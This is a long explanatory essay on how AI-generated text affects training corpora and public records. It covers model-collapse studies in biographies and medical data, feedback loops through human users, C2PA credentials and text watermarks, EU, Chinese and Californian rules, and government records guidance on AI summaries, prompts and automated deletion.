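*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests whether repeatedly training a model on its own output strengthens its stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. They then gave it the first 30 tokens of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it further on the results. They did this five times. After each round, they showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician.

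Training on the human biographies alone raised a score for the gap between men and women from 10.3 to 13.2, and the score then rose to 19.4 over the five rounds. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, which exaggerated patterns already in the human biographies.

The researchers conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show any damage to the model. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on a general knowledge test barely moved. But by the fifth round the test score had dropped from 42 to 32, which a developer would surely notice. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's output is usually easier to predict than human writing.

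In a second series, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test, so the smaller gap may only mean that it performed poorly for both men and women. The experiment shows that repeated training can strengthen a stereotype in a small model, but not that it always does so or how large the effect would be in a large model.

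### Four generations of medical records

Medicine is a good field for studying rare cases because they matter so much there. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained several models on medical text and images.

| Material | Amount | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 216,307 | GPT-2 |
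| Notes from several specialties | 790 | GPT-2 |
| Records of glaucoma patients in Beijing | 1,000 | Qwen3-8B |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 9,464 | GPT-2 medium |
| Chest X-rays with their reports | 9,781 | R2GenGPT, which writes reports from images |
| Chest X-rays alone | 5,534 | A diffusion model |

In each case, the first model trained on real material and generated a synthetic replacement for it. The second model trained only on that replacement and generated another, and so on for four synthetic generations. For text, each new model started from the same pretrained version, so the damage had to come from the training data rather than from repeatedly adjusting one model.

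This is a severe test because hospitals have years of older records, and doctors correct at least some AI drafts before filing them. The results show what could happen if both safeguards failed completely, and don't estimate what is happening in hospitals now.

#### What disappeared

The vocabulary of the X-ray reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, 95% of the reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the researchers checked. The remaining findings were mostly common ones, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

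Some of this loss may come from how the researchers generated the reports. They set the temperature to 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Suppose the choice is between a word with a 90% probability and one with 10%. At this temperature, the rarer word appears about 4% of the time. If each new model learned the reduced rate exactly and generated text in the same way, the word would appear about once in every 9,400 choices after four rounds.

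R2GenGPT was given real X-rays in every generation, but this didn't prevent the collapse. The share of its reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a confirmed abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at around 20%, so the extra failures were mainly omissions. The earlier studies of AI scribes suggest that omissions are also harder to notice than invented findings.

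Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives both 40% and 60% as the share of the first model's reports that described the X-ray as normal. In one analysis the last model detects only 30% of collapsed lungs, but in another it reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. The direction of the main results is consistent, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

In the synthetic X-ray images, the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and the apparent ages narrowed towards middle age. A model trained on those images would have fewer examples of women, young adults and old people to learn from.

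#### More words but less medicine

In the glaucoma records, the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent, and the names of drugs and procedures declined too. Yet the number of different words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456, and two other common measures of diversity also rose. He and colleagues say that much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant. They had penalised repetition when generating these records, which may have pushed the model towards irrelevant words.

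The discharge instructions were similarly misleading. They contained more medical terms in total, but only because they were much longer. Useful advice, such as when to take a medicine or return to the doctor, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 instances per 1,000 words. A hospital that tracked only vocabulary or the number of medical terms could have concluded that its records were improving.

Four successive models also wrote discharge summaries for the same 25 patients, and two doctors edited all 100 until they were fit to use. The doctors changed 57% of the text from the first model, which in this test had trained on real summaries, and about 88% from the third and fourth. The later models were clearly worse, but the first was also weak. At Davis, physicians changed only 9% of the words in the median AI draft. Better models might lose rare findings more slowly, or the losses might get less attention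 because the prose needs fewer corrections.

#### The remedies tested

He and colleagues tried three remedies on X-ray reports, using GPT-2 and 5,000 reports per generation unless stated otherwise. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on real reports after four generations. A model trained only on real reports scored about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 |
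| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

The model handled real reports worse when trained on more synthetic text, but including even 25% real text prevented most of this damage. This fits the earlier theoretical results on fresh data.

Real data helped much less with the variety of the models' writing. With 25% real data and no filtering, the last model used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 used by the model with no real data. Filtering raised this to 93, which is still very few. A model can apparently predict unusual reports fairly well but hardly ever write one, so developers need to check both its predictions and its writing.

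The filter used selection to protect rare cases. It kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and prioritized the least typical real reports. Always selecting the most typical reports would have had the opposite effect. Filtering also helped with images, where 25% real data with filtering came close to the quality of 50% real data without it.

The remedies were less reliable for demographic bias. Using half real images kept the share of men at 52.6%, almost the same as in the original data, but the results did not improve steadily as the proportion of real images rose. Adding more synthetic images did not reduce the bias.

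### People who adopt what models write

The loop can run through people as well as through training data. Someone reads a chatbot's answer, picks up a phrase or an opinion, and later uses it in a letter or at a meeting. A corpus of only human writing could therefore still reflect what models had written. Researchers have measured parts of this loop, simulated all of it, and speculated about its long-term effects.

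#### Measurements

Short-term influence has the strongest evidence. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) reviews several experiments. Jakesch and colleagues found that a writing assistant set up to favour one side of a debate changed what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Yakura and colleagues report that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release, and that people adopt a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. Most of this research covers single sessions, so it can't show whether the effects last or build up.

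Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a longer-term effect in WildChat in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They analysed messages from about 167,000 users over a year and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since the new version might have learned from more recent human text. It did at all three switches they could test.

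The evidence is weaker for individual users. Among the most active 1%, all six measures of variety fell after new versions arrived, but only two did so by a statistically significant amount. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version may simply attract different requests, and what people ask a chatbot about is not the same as what they believe. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one.

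#### Simulations and proofs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the whole loop with 100 agents, all run on the model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent started with an opinion from a Reddit debate on a subject such as population decline or the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, an "authority" run on the same model summarised everyone's opinions, and the agents read the summary and updated their own. Opinions were divided at the start, but on all four topics they converged near one end of the scale.

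The agents received no new evidence, and their instructions specified how much to trust the authority. They were also copies of one model, so they may have agreed more easily than people would. The simulation shows that a loop like this can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence of whether, or how quickly, real people would converge.

A mathematical version shows how the error arises. Many people each estimate some quantity from their own noisy evidence. An AI combines their estimates and reports the result, and people treat it as independent evidence even though it already includes their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group settles on a wrong answer if this is greater than 1:

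**number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI**

Here a trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, the result exceeds 1 if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. The repeated evidence then grows exponentially, so new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate, soon hardly matters.

That threshold may be less alarming than it sounds, because trust in each individual would probably fall as the group grew. The proof also shows only that the final answer is wrong, and the error could be trivial. It assumes that people never learn to discount what the AI tells them. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human data, could counteract the effect.

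*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of influence with selection. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, people's tastes are fixed, so the most appealing item wins even if it starts out rare. In the newer work, tastes drift towards whatever the current generative model produces. People come to like what they see most often, so an item can win because it was common at the start. In the flood example, readers used to tidy accounts would gradually find rambling ones harder to take seriously, and the 1.2 to 1 preference would grow.

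Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their proof guarantees it only when one item already makes up more than three quarters of the output and people's tastes are close to it, so a slight early lead may not be enough. With enough real data in every round, the system instead reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. Experiments with generated images and news text supported both results. The proof covers a single model, but readers get text from many. Having many models may help less than one would hope, since *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines several models that learn from one another and finds that even well-meant selection can backfire.

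#### A conjecture about language

Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that machine-written phrases could become part of a community's ordinary language. In this process, which they call "recursive semantic normalization", people and institutions keep reusing a model's wording until it helps settle how something is normally said. Suppose an AI tool describes every complaint to a council as "residents raised concerns". Officials copy the phrase into reports, and after a few years residents use it in their own letters. The record would contain less anger than the residents felt, even though they wrote the letters themselves.

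This differs from model collapse because it doesn't require retraining a model. It also comes earlier, since it affects what people write before a crawler collects it. If it happens, removing AI-written text from a corpus would not remove the models' influence.

The proposal is conceptual, and Liapis and Panagopoulos present the existing studies as illustrations, not proof. They also set out what would count against the proposal. Researchers would have to show that models caused a change in language that would not have happened anyway, which is difficult. Scientists' English, for example, was already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT.

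## Provenance standards and what they can prove

A corpus builder who wants to remove AI-written text, or study it separately, first has to identify it. Detectors based on wording are unreliable on single pages, so companies and governments have turned to marks that a provider adds when its model produces the text. A mark can be good evidence that a model was involved, but it provides little evidence of what happened before the model started writing.

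Suppose the council in the earlier road example also holds a two-hour public meeting. Fourteen residents speak, and one raises the step-free route to the clinic. An AI assistant turns the 15,000-word transcript into a 300-word summary that covers noise, cost and the vote but leaves out the clinic. The clerk corrects two names, publishes the summary as a PDF and pastes the text into a web page. The council then deletes the recording and the transcript.

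### Two meanings of provenance

In computing, provenance usually means the origin of a single file or dataset and the changes made to it since. For the road summary, that would be the assistant's name, the date and the clerk's two corrections. Archivists use the word more broadly. They would also look for related records, such as the agenda and the residents' letters, and for the circumstances surrounding the summary, such as the clerk's rules for minutes and the decision to destroy the recording.

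Some archivists define provenance more broadly. Tom Nesmith gives the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes Steinbruck and the company he worked for, but also the Aboriginal communities who wrote on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal, and the editors who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999.

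The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, works mainly with the first meaning. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), its members Longpre, Mahari and colleagues argue that developers bundle data without checking where it came from, and that the consequences are hard to undo. The image collection LAION-5B was withdrawn only after people reported thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model are unreliable, so developers need to know about problems before training. The group wants documentation that software can search, that others can verify, and that still names the original sources after someone repackages the data.

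A later audit supports their case. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced nearly 4,000 public datasets back to their sources, sometimes through a chain of websites and papers. Only about a quarter of the datasets had non-commercial licences, but over 80% of the content came from sources that restricted its use. Someone who read only a dataset's own licence would often have missed those restrictions.

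Critics from archival studies object that this approach reduces provenance to finding the rights holder. It treats "creators" mainly as copyright owners and largely leaves out the workers who label data and the people the data describes. A search for rights holders would never find the resident's missing objection, because nobody owns the copyright in it.

The criticism is fair about the Initiative's emphasis but somewhat harsh. The Initiative's list of useful metadata includes how people, organisations or models created the data, and the 2025 audit also examined whose data it was. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the content, while those in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text. A small team can also check licences for thousands of datasets, whereas reconstructing the circumstances of each record, as an archivist would, takes far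 more work.

### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is a group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft. C2PA's *Content Credentials* is a technical standard for attaching signed information to a file. In outline, it works like this:

1. The software that makes or edits the file writes a list of statements about it, such as "an AI model generated this".
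2. It calculates a hash of the content, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key. A certificate links that key to a company or product.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

If all the checks succeed, the reader knows that the key holder vouched for those statements and that the content has not changed since. The signer is usually the company behind the software, so the credential may not identify the person who used the software. A valid signature also does not show that the statements are true or that the content is complete, so the road summary would pass every check even with the clinic left out.

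If the clerk makes the two corrections in software that supports C2PA, the software can add a second signed entry that refers back to the first. Other software may drop the credential when saving, or leave one whose hash no longer matches. A mismatch shows that something changed after signing, but a reader can't tell from that whether the clerk fixed a name or deleted a paragraph.

#### Credentials for plain text

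Credentials suit photographs and PDFs better than plain text. Text copied out of a PDF loses the file's metadata. Screenshots and format conversions can also strip it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Earlier guidance from C2PA listed text among the formats that could not hold a credential and suggested storing the credential separately.

Newer versions of the standard support text. The documentation for the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in version 2.4: a block of code in a web page, a comment in a structured file, and a string of invisible characters in ordinary text. The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting. According to the documentation for another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the standard recommends them only where no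 other method is feasible. If a newspaper quotes one paragraph of the summary, it may leave out the characters. Even if it includes them, the hash of the full text won't match the excerpt.

When developers build a corpus, they extract the readable text from a web page and discard the code around it, including any credential stored there. Many also clean up unusual characters. A page that the council signed correctly could therefore enter a corpus as unsigned text, unless the developer checked the credential first and stored the result with the document.

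### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words, so copying the text also copies the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model often has several suitable next words and normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead.

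A simplified version has three steps:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next token according to its usual probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, with equal chances.
3. The model uses the candidate with the higher score, or picks either one if they tie.

About half the tokens in unmarked text will score 1. When the two candidates differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. If d is the share of positions where the candidates differ, then for marked text:

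**expected average score = 1/2 + d/4**

Each token is still chosen as often as before when averaged over many keys, so the method doesn't bias the model towards particular words. The formula also shows why some texts are hard to watermark. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* in which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both candidates will be the same word, so the watermark can't affect which word is chosen.

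A detector with the key adds up the scores and checks whether there are more 1s than chance would plausibly produce. The table shows roughly how often it would catch marked text if d is 0.5, each score depends on a token and the four before it, and the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000.

| Length | Unedited | One token in ten changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 9% | 2% |
| 200 tokens | 68% | 16% |
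| 400 tokens | 98% | 44% |
| 800 tokens | Almost 100% | 86% |

SynthID-Text repeats the contest many times for each token, so real detectors should do better than this, but the pattern is still informative. The road summary is about 400 tokens long, and the clerk's two corrections would hardly affect detection. But minutes are full of names, motions and vote counts, which leave little choice of words. If d were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the detector would catch the unedited summary only about 28% of the time.

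Published evidence on robustness is less precise. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word, and gives no detection rates for either. In 2024, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues described watermarks as vulnerable to removal, especially in text. There is better evidence that watermarks don't reduce quality. Google DeepMind watermarked some Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

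#### What a detected watermark means

Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Translations carry the watermark too, because Claude chooses every word. If a resident writes to the council in Somali and has Claude translate the letter, a watermark detector will flag the English version as AI output, even though every argument in it is the resident's. If a resident writes in English and asks only for a grammar check, the letter will probably carry no detectable watermark. A corpus builder who discarded all watermarked text would lose more letters from people who need translation than from those who don't.

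The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote something. Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that watermark text, including several released before the EU required it. Six of the older models may not watermark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature. Text that a model wrote before it gained the watermark has none, and neither does text from models whose makers don't use one.

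Access to detectors is also limited. Anthropic's is in private preview for selected companies and for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers. It recognises only Claude's watermark, because other providers have their own keys. A corpus builder who ran ten such detectors, each wrongly flagging one human text in 1,000, would flag about 1% of human texts. In a collection of several billion documents, that could mean tens of millions of mistakes.

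### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that a late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The amendment did not postpone a separate duty to visibly label certain published material.

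The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) sets out how providers can comply. The code is voluntary, and by Anthropic's count about 190 organisations have signed it. Files need signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. Providers must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so users should not have to try each one.

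Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* notes that the marking duty excludes systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. These exceptions seem to cover a grammar check but probably not a summary that shrinks 15,000 words to 300.

The road summary would probably still carry no visible label. The labelling duty covers AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The clerk's review could meet that condition. Under the code, the council would have to name the responsible person and document its review process, but Freshfields points out that it need not record each review. A historian would then have no way to tell whether the clerk compared the summary with the transcript or only noticed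 two misspelt names.

An early draft of the code would have made publishers distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, a distinction that matters a great deal to anyone using a text as evidence. The final version dropped that requirement but offers optional icons for the two cases.

China and California have chosen different rules:

| | AI-generated text | Training data |
|---|---|---|
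| EU | Machine-readable mark, plus a visible label on some published text | Public summary for general-purpose models |
| China | Visible label in many cases, plus a label in file metadata | Explanation to regulators when they inspect a provider |
| California | Not covered by the main labelling law | Public summary for generative AI systems |

China's labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require online platforms to check the metadata of what users post. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and suspected to be AI-generated if the platform finds other signs. These three levels convey uncertainty more accurately than a single label would.

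California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video from large providers, but not text, so it would not require a mark on the road summary. An amendment in October 2025 moved the act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

California's training-data law has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including when the data was collected, whether anyone cleaned or modified it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The EU's requirement for a similar summary has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Such summaries could show that a developer trained on web pages from 2026, but they are too general to show whether the council's page was among them or which pages a filter removed.

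### Documenting a dataset

Researchers have proposed more detailed ways to describe training data. Datasheets, data statements and data cards are documents in which dataset makers record who collected the material, how, for what purpose and with what known biases. The Data Nutrition Label, modelled on food labels, has 55 questions, most of them answered in free text. These formats help a careful reader, but software can't easily search or combine free text from thousands of datasets.

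Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage, detail and accuracy. Common Crawl covers much of the web and reliably records each page's address and the time of the crawl, but little else. The dataset platform Hugging Face has richer descriptions, but volunteers write them and often make mistakes or leave them incomplete. The Data Provenance Initiative's own records are detailed and accurate because experts compile them by hand, which limits how many datasets they can cover.

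Basic facts about synthetic data can be lost quickly. In the Initiative's audit, the most common source of synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%, although recording the version when the data was generated would have taken a few seconds. ChatGPT has run on many models, so a researcher who later discovered that one of those models overgeneralised medical findings couldn't tell which of these datasets to check.

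Better forms alone won't fix this. Archivists treat description as a job for trained staff, who infer what they can about a record and revise the account when new evidence appears. A form that someone fills in once, on the day of release, can't do that. Longpre and colleagues also warn that heavy documentation rules could favour large companies that can afford them, and that a poor standard could create false confidence in bad data.

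### Text from before 2022

Anyone who doubts the labels can rely on dates instead. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so people wrote nearly all the text that a crawler had saved by the end of 2021. The programmer John Graham-Cumming compares such text to low-background steel, which scientists value because it was made before the first nuclear explosions and so contains less radioactive contamination.

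A page can display any date its owner likes, so the date has to come from an archived copy. A snapshot stored in 2021 can't contain a paragraph written in 2026.

Old text is also needed to check whether later records have changed. Suppose complaints make up 20% of the sentences in a council's published minutes from 2015 to 2021, and 8% after it adopts an AI note-taker. Residents may have become happier, or the council may have changed its rules. But if similar councils that kept human minute-takers stayed near 20%, the AI note-taker becomes a more likely explanation.

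But web text from before ChatGPT was never a fair sample of humanity. It contains spam, advertising and machine translation, and little from people who had no internet access or wrote mainly in private messages. The filters that removed African American Language from C4 were applied to pages from this period. Some people are missing because they chose to block crawlers or delete their pages, so later collectors should hesitate to treat every gap as a fault. A corpus builder who restored the proportions of 2021 would also reproduce these gaps.

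The reference will become less useful each year. Someone who turns 16 in 2032 was five in 2021, too young to have written any of it. The maintainer of wordfreq, a database of how often people use words in many languages, stopped updating it because AI-generated text had made newer web data unreliable. Its figures remain a good record of usage up to 2021, but they can't show which words people have adopted since. Models have a similar problem. In their earlier study of training data, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that models did worse on text from a different period than their training data, and that further training on newer examples did not fully correct this.

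So the old text works better as a baseline than as a substitute for new records. To extend that baseline, archives would need recent material, such as meeting recordings, handwritten letters or interviews, whose human origin they can establish in some other way.

### How to detect an omission

Even if every scheme worked perfectly for the road summary, none would give a reader any reason to suspect that someone had spoken about a clinic. The PDF's credential would show that a certain assistant generated the text on a certain day, and the watermark would confirm it on the web page. The developer's training-data summary would mention local government websites.

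Only the transcript or recording could reveal that objection. The assistant's instructions would be the next best evidence. If they were "list motions, decisions and the main themes of public comment", a reader would know that points raised by only one person were likely to be missing, though not what they were. The EU code doesn't require providers to keep either. Its optional measures on logging create no general commitment to retain users' prompts, which is sensible for privacy but means that somebody else has to preserve the instructions.

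C2PA could help a little, because a credential can refer to the source material and include its hash. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted transcript from its hash. But if a resident had kept a copy, the hash could prove that it was the transcript the assistant had summarised, and the missing objection could be restored.

The schemes also have to last, because an archive may want to check the summary in 2060, when the provider may no longer exist. Bontcheva and colleagues address part of this problem. They say a provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that can read older marks, or hand it to the authorities if the provider closes without a successor. Users can also download a signed detection result that includes a hash and a timestamp. An archive could run the check when it acquires a record and keep the result, so it wouldn't need the detector to still work decades later.

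The code encourages providers to record the name of the system, the company and the time of generation, and it allows them to add the model version. A future corpus builder would need more than that:

| Information | Example for the road summary | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Author and model | Assistant's name and version; clerk as editor | Finding records affected by a known fault |
| Dates | Meeting, drafting, editing and capture | Separating old events from newly written accounts |
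| Source | Two-hour recording, 15,000-word transcript | Showing how much the assistant condensed |
| Fate of the source | Deleted after 30 days; hash kept | Showing whether anyone can check for omissions |
| Selection rules | Instructions and template | Showing what kinds of statement are likely to be missing |
| Coverage | 14 residents spoke; 5 of their points appear | Estimating how much survived |
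| Human changes | Two names corrected; transcript not consulted | Judging how much the review is worth |
| Related records | Agenda, letters, video, earlier drafts | Restoring context |
| Permissions | Public meeting; home addresses removed | Protecting the people described |
| Later processing | Near-copies removed; quality score | Tracing losses inside the corpus |

Longpre and colleagues' list already covers authorship, dates, sources and permissions. An archivist would add what happened to the source, the selection rules and the coverage, all of which are easy to record while the transcript still exists. The meeting software could count the speakers automatically, though a person should check how many of their points the summary includes.

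The coverage figures would give corpus builders a number they usually lack, the first rate in the retention chain described earlier. Here it is 5 out of 14, or about 36%. Comparing groups would require separate counts, such as the number of disabled residents, and in a meeting of 14 such a count could identify someone. A council could avoid this by publishing only yearly totals.

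## Who decides what is recorded

In the road example, somebody had to decide that the law allowed the council to delete its recording and transcript. Several governments have published guidance on how records laws apply to AI. Publishers and the people who appear in records also make choices that affect what later models can learn.

### Which version becomes the official record

In the United States, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) decides when federal agencies may destroy records. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reports that NARA sent agencies a memo on AI dated 21 August. Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an AI-written meeting summary is probably a federal record if an employee circulates it or the agency adopts it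 as the official account. If the employee keeps it only as a reminder, it probably isn't a record, and they can delete it without NARA's approval.

Recordings have a separate rule. According to NARA's *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records*, an agency may destroy a recording of a meeting once it has a full transcript, or once it has detailed minutes if it made the recording specifically to produce them. The rule doesn't cover interviews, interrogations, or recordings that the agency needs as evidence of how it made a decision. It isn't clear from the page, last updated in June 2023, whether a 300-word AI summary counts as detailed minutes. If it does, an agency could follow the rule and still lose the record of an objection like the one about the clinic.

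In Australia, what agencies must keep depends more on the meeting's importance. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* allows agencies to discard draft AI transcripts of routine, low-level meetings once they have accepted and filed the minutes. For significant or sensitive matters, agencies must keep AI output that contributed substantially to the final record. Staff who file an unchecked AI transcript should state in its title or notes that AI generated it and that the content is unconfirmed. A historian would learn more from that note than from a general AI label.

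The New Zealand government gives the example of a team that uses AI to summarise recordings of its meetings. The government says the team may need to keep the summaries, any staff edits and a short note of which tool it used, but doesn't list the audio.

Treating AI notes like any other notes is sensible for a single meeting. The risk arises when thousands of offices use the same software and delete their recordings, the only evidence that could reveal an error common to all of them. An agency could reduce that risk cheaply by keeping the recordings of a random 1% of its meetings.

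### Who can see the prompts

A chat history can add information that an official file lacks. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarises an investigation by the reporter Steven Hsieh, who obtained 1,974 ChatGPT sessions belonging to Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. ChatGPT drafted complete ordinances from single prompts. It also wrote an anti-discrimination policy that the city passed four days later, with only the contact details changed. Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, but nobody told the council before its votes that AI had written the text. The minutes of those votes presumably don't mention AI, so only the chat history shows how little people contributed to the wording.

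Governments differ on whether officials must keep such prompts:

| Place | When to keep a prompt |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies | If someone saves it in an agency system and circulates it or uses it officially |
| Australian federal agencies | Usually not, unless it is needed as evidence of how staff produced an important record |
| New Zealand | If people need it to understand how staff produced a document |
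| Queensland | For the minimum period that applies to the public record |
| New South Wales | With the AI-generated record, along with the name of the software |
| King County, Washington | If it concerns county business, for a period that depends on its content |

The last three rows come from the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records*, the NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* and guidance from King County. The American federal rule is among the narrowest. Under NARA's memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" text stored only in a ChatGPT account. Even a prompt that counts as a record may be an "intermediary" record, which the agency can destroy after producing the next document.

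Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their AI use. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) compares prompts to the names of the people who help write a policy, which the public is already entitled to know. But keeping every prompt has drawbacks. Many prompts are trivial, some contain personal details about members of the public, and officials who expect a newspaper to print their half-formed questions may switch to a private account. Keeping prompts only when AI wrote most of a law or policy, as in Kingsland, would avoid most of these problems.

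### Software that recommends what to destroy

Governments now hold far more digital material than archivists can read. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that Australian agencies held about 1.03 million terabytes in 2025, up from 425,000 a year earlier. Only 15% of the agencies used AI to manage information.

The British Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review* describes how the department dealt with a backlog of old files. Its software scores each file against a list of words and phrases that archivists associate with important or worthless material. A word counts for more if it is common in the file but rare in the collection. The software also uses the file format and, if it can't read the contents, the file's name and location. For example, it would recommend deleting an unreadable PDF called "RE inv: August workshop". The team considered machine learning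 but didn't have enough labelled files to train a model, so the software is closer to the word-scoring filters described earlier than to a chatbot.

The team has used the system on 5.1 million files and permanently deleted 1,663,180 of them in July 2022. In a pilot, the software was right at least 99.4% of the time, compared with about 99% for human reviewers. Before any deletion, an archivist tests the results on a sample and a senior records officer must approve the deletion by email. Nobody can appeal after a file is deleted. The team keeps the search code and a list of what it deleted, whereas reviewers under the old manual process often kept no record of their reasons.

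A system with 99.4% accuracy could still delete most of the valuable files if they are rare. Suppose 10,000 files in a collection of a million are worth keeping. A system that deleted 6,000 of those and made no other mistakes would be 99.4% accurate. An archive therefore also needs to know what share of the valuable files survived. Small samples add to the uncertainty. The Cabinet Office considers 1,000 random files enough to test a very large collection, but six errors in such a sample would be consistent with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 1.3%. The top of that range is above the department's 1% limit for wrongful deletions.

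Without software, records may not be reviewed at all. UKRI's *AI for accountability* says an AI system can now review more than 11 million records in one cycle, and that clearing the backlog without it would have taken 59 years or dozens of extra staff.

#### A museum that decided against AI

In *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (2026), Watkins and Twist describe a trial at New Zealand's national museum, which had 32,000 of its own records to appraise. They used an OpenAI model to match descriptions of the records to the legal categories that determine whether the museum keeps a record, transfers it to the national archives or destroys it. At first the model invented categories. After they simplified the list and added automatic checks, it chose a plausible category about 75% of the time. It processed 1,000 records in three and a half hours for about NZ$12.

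The museum still decided not to use it. Many descriptions were broad enough to fit several categories, and checking the model's choices took a long time. A file about past research could count as "research", which the museum would keep, or as agency history, which it would send to the national archives. The model had no information about how that choice would affect researchers or the museum's work on the colonial origins of its collections. Watkins and Twist concluded that the museum should probably improve its descriptions first.

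After discussing privacy and cultural concerns with a curator of Māori knowledge, the team had also removed notes on provenance and the names of people and places. This protected the people in the records but may also have removed some context the model needed.

#### What a human check can catch

The Government of Western Australia's *Artificial intelligence and record keeping* (2026) requires human oversight whenever an agency disposes of records. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer can see. The Cabinet Office's archivists can open the files before deleting them, but someone who sees only an AI summary of a folder can't tell what it left out.

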